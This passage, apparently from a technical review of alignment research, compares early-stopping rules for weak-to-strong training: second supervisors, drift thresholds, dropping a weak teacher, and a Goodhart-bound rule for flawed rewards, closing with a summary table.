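Poisson noise is stronger in brighter areas, which makes a small set of hidden pixels less representative of the whole picture. On two of four sets of medical scans with this noise, the hidden-pixel rule did worse than moving variance. Huang and colleagues computed the moving variance over 1,000 steps, ten times Wang and colleagues' default, so the comparison may understate how well moving variance can do.

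### A second supervisor as the reference

The equivalent of a second noisy copy is a second supervisor whose errors are independent of the first one's. The overseer trains the student on the first supervisor's labels and stops when its disagreement with the second is lowest. If the second supervisor has an error rate of $e_2$ below one half, and its errors are unrelated to the student's, this disagreement is

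$$e_2 + (1-2e_2)\,s,$$

which falls and rises with *s*. Suppose $e_2$ is 0.3. The student in the first example has an error rate of 28% midway and 36% late in training, so its disagreement with the second supervisor rises from 41% to 44%. The overseer correctly keeps the midway checkpoint without having to know either supervisor's error rate.

This fails if the two supervisors share their mistakes. Suppose the second is still wrong on 30 questions, all of which the first also gets wrong, and the student copies shared and unshared mistakes at the same rate. Disagreement with the second supervisor then falls from 25% midway to 15% late in training, so the overseer keeps the worse checkpoint.

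Huang and colleagues calculated the effect of partly shared noise. In their model, the network has learned the whole picture and a fraction α of all the noise. If *S* is the size of the shared noise and *N* the size of the independent noise, both as variances, the comparison is lowest at

$$\alpha = \frac{S}{S+N},$$

although the best value is zero. If the shared part is a tenth of the independent part, α is 9% and the rule stops close to the best image. If the two are equal, the rule accepts half of the noise. If all of the noise is shared, it accepts all of it.

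Held-out labels from the same supervisor largely repeat the mistakes in its training labels, which explains why students lost about 10 PGR points on the language tasks when those labels decided when to stop. The smoothed multi-scale rules would not help, because they also rely on the noise averaging to zero. An overseer would do better with a second supervisor that makes different mistakes, even if it is less accurate. Lower accuracy only flattens the validation curve, whereas shared mistakes move its minimum.

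### Stopping when the student has drifted far enough

The rules so far depend on finding a minimum. *SelfAdapt* (Reith, Franzen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how far a pretrained model may move from its starting point. It takes models that outline cells in microscope images and adapts each one to a new kind of image without correct labels. The model being adapted, the student, trains on labels from a teacher, which is a running average of the student's earlier versions.

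The student's confidence was no use for deciding when to stop, because it kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. Two measures of drift worked better. The first is the share of cells that the original model found but the current one misses, and the second is the average distance between the two models' internal representations of an image. Reith and colleagues chose a threshold for each measure using one run for which they had correct labels, then applied the same thresholds everywhere. They recovered the following shares of the improvement that was possible with the best stopping point:

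| Dataset | Missed cells | Distance between representations |
|---|---|---|
| TissueNet, nuclei (source of the thresholds) | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| TissueNet, whole cells | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| LiveCell, whole cells | 52.8% | 71.5% |

The thresholds worked well on images from the same collection and less well on LiveCell, whose images look quite different. For a LiveCell model already trained on correct labels, stopping based on missed cells left it slightly worse than before. Reith and colleagues also tuned a penalty on parameter changes separately for each model and dataset, which would be harder without ground truth.

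This test is closer to weak-to-strong training than the others, because a pretrained model learns from imperfect machine-made labels. An overseer could measure how far students have drifted when they perform best on tasks with known answers, and stop at the same drift on the task that matters. This assumes that students start copying errors after about the same drift on both kinds of task, which is doubtful if the known answers come mainly from easy questions. The method makes no explicit assumption about noise.

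### Dropping the supervisor once the student catches up

A weak model can also speed up a strong model's training without being its only source of labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, Li, Chai and Heide (2026) train a student on correct labels and, early in training, add a loss term that pushes its predictions toward a weaker model's. Once the student has scored at least as well as the weaker model on two validations in a row, they drop that term and continue with correct labels alone.

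In the best case, a weaker model's help let a student reach 65% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after 4 epochs instead of 19. The weaker model's own accuracy was 70.7%, and the student eventually reached 77.1% with or without its help. A much weaker model slowed the student, which then needed 37 epochs to reach 65%.

Li and colleagues use ground truth in both the main loss and the validation score, and neither part of their rule works without it. On held-out weak labels, the supervisor agrees with itself 100% of the time, so the student can never score higher. If weak labels are all the student has, dropping them ends training as soon as the student is as accurate as its supervisor, when PGR is only about 0. The rule makes sense only if the student can switch to a training signal better than the supervisor's labels. The confidence loss is a partial substitute, but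 it follows a fixed schedule, with no test of whether the student has matched the supervisor's accuracy.

### Stopping before a flawed reward does harm

Developers often train a reward model on preference labels, then train another model to earn a high reward from it. If the labels came from a weak supervisor, the reward is flawed, so this second stage also needs a stopping point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives one for cases where the overseer knows a limit on how wrong the reward can be.

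An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the total reward is a linear function of that point. The flawed reward and the true reward therefore each have a direction in which they rise fastest. To use the stopping rule, the overseer must know an upper bound θ on the angle between these two directions.

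A training step that makes an angle φ with the flawed reward's direction makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true one. The step is therefore certain not to reduce the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. This gives the rule: continue as long as

$$\frac{\text{gain in flawed reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \ge \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible gain}.$$

For θ = 30°, training stops when the flawed reward rises at less than half the steepest possible rate, and for θ = 60°, at less than 87% of that rate. Early steps usually go almost exactly in the direction that raises the flawed reward fastest. Later the agent has to turn away from that direction because it reaches limits, such as already taking an action every time.

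Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule and the correct angle, it never fell. But the rule also stopped runs in which the true reward would have kept rising, and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

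Unlike the other rules here, this one has a guarantee that covers errors of any pattern, including systematic ones, as long as the angle is within the bound. It requires assuming the worst true reward that the bound allows. If θ is too large, training stops earlier than necessary but remains safe. If θ is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would without any stopping rule. Expert judgments of the agent's behaviour could help estimate θ, but for a large model even the frequencies are hard to compute.

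### Comparing the rules

The default, stopping on held-out weak labels, is included for comparison:

| Rule | What the overseer must have | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on held-out weak labels | More labels from the same supervisor | The student learns the supervisor's pattern of errors |
| Disagreement equals the error rate | The supervisor's error rate | The student copies many errors before it has learned the truth |
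| Label Wave | Nothing beyond the training run | Few labels are wrong, or the student learns the errors without confusion |
| Moving variance | Nothing beyond the training run | The variation reaches its minimum too early or keeps falling |
| SURE | The noise level, and independent Gaussian noise | The errors are systematic, or a single estimate is far off |
| Lowest disagreement with a second supervisor | A supervisor with independent errors | The two supervisors share mistakes |
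| Drift from the starting model | A similar task with correct labels | Students on the new task start copying errors at a different point |
| Dropping the supervisor once the student catches up | Correct labels for training and validation | The supervisor is much too weak, or nothing better can replace it |
| Stopping under a flawed reward | A bound on the angle between the flawed and true rewards | The bound is too small; if it is too large, the agent loses reward |
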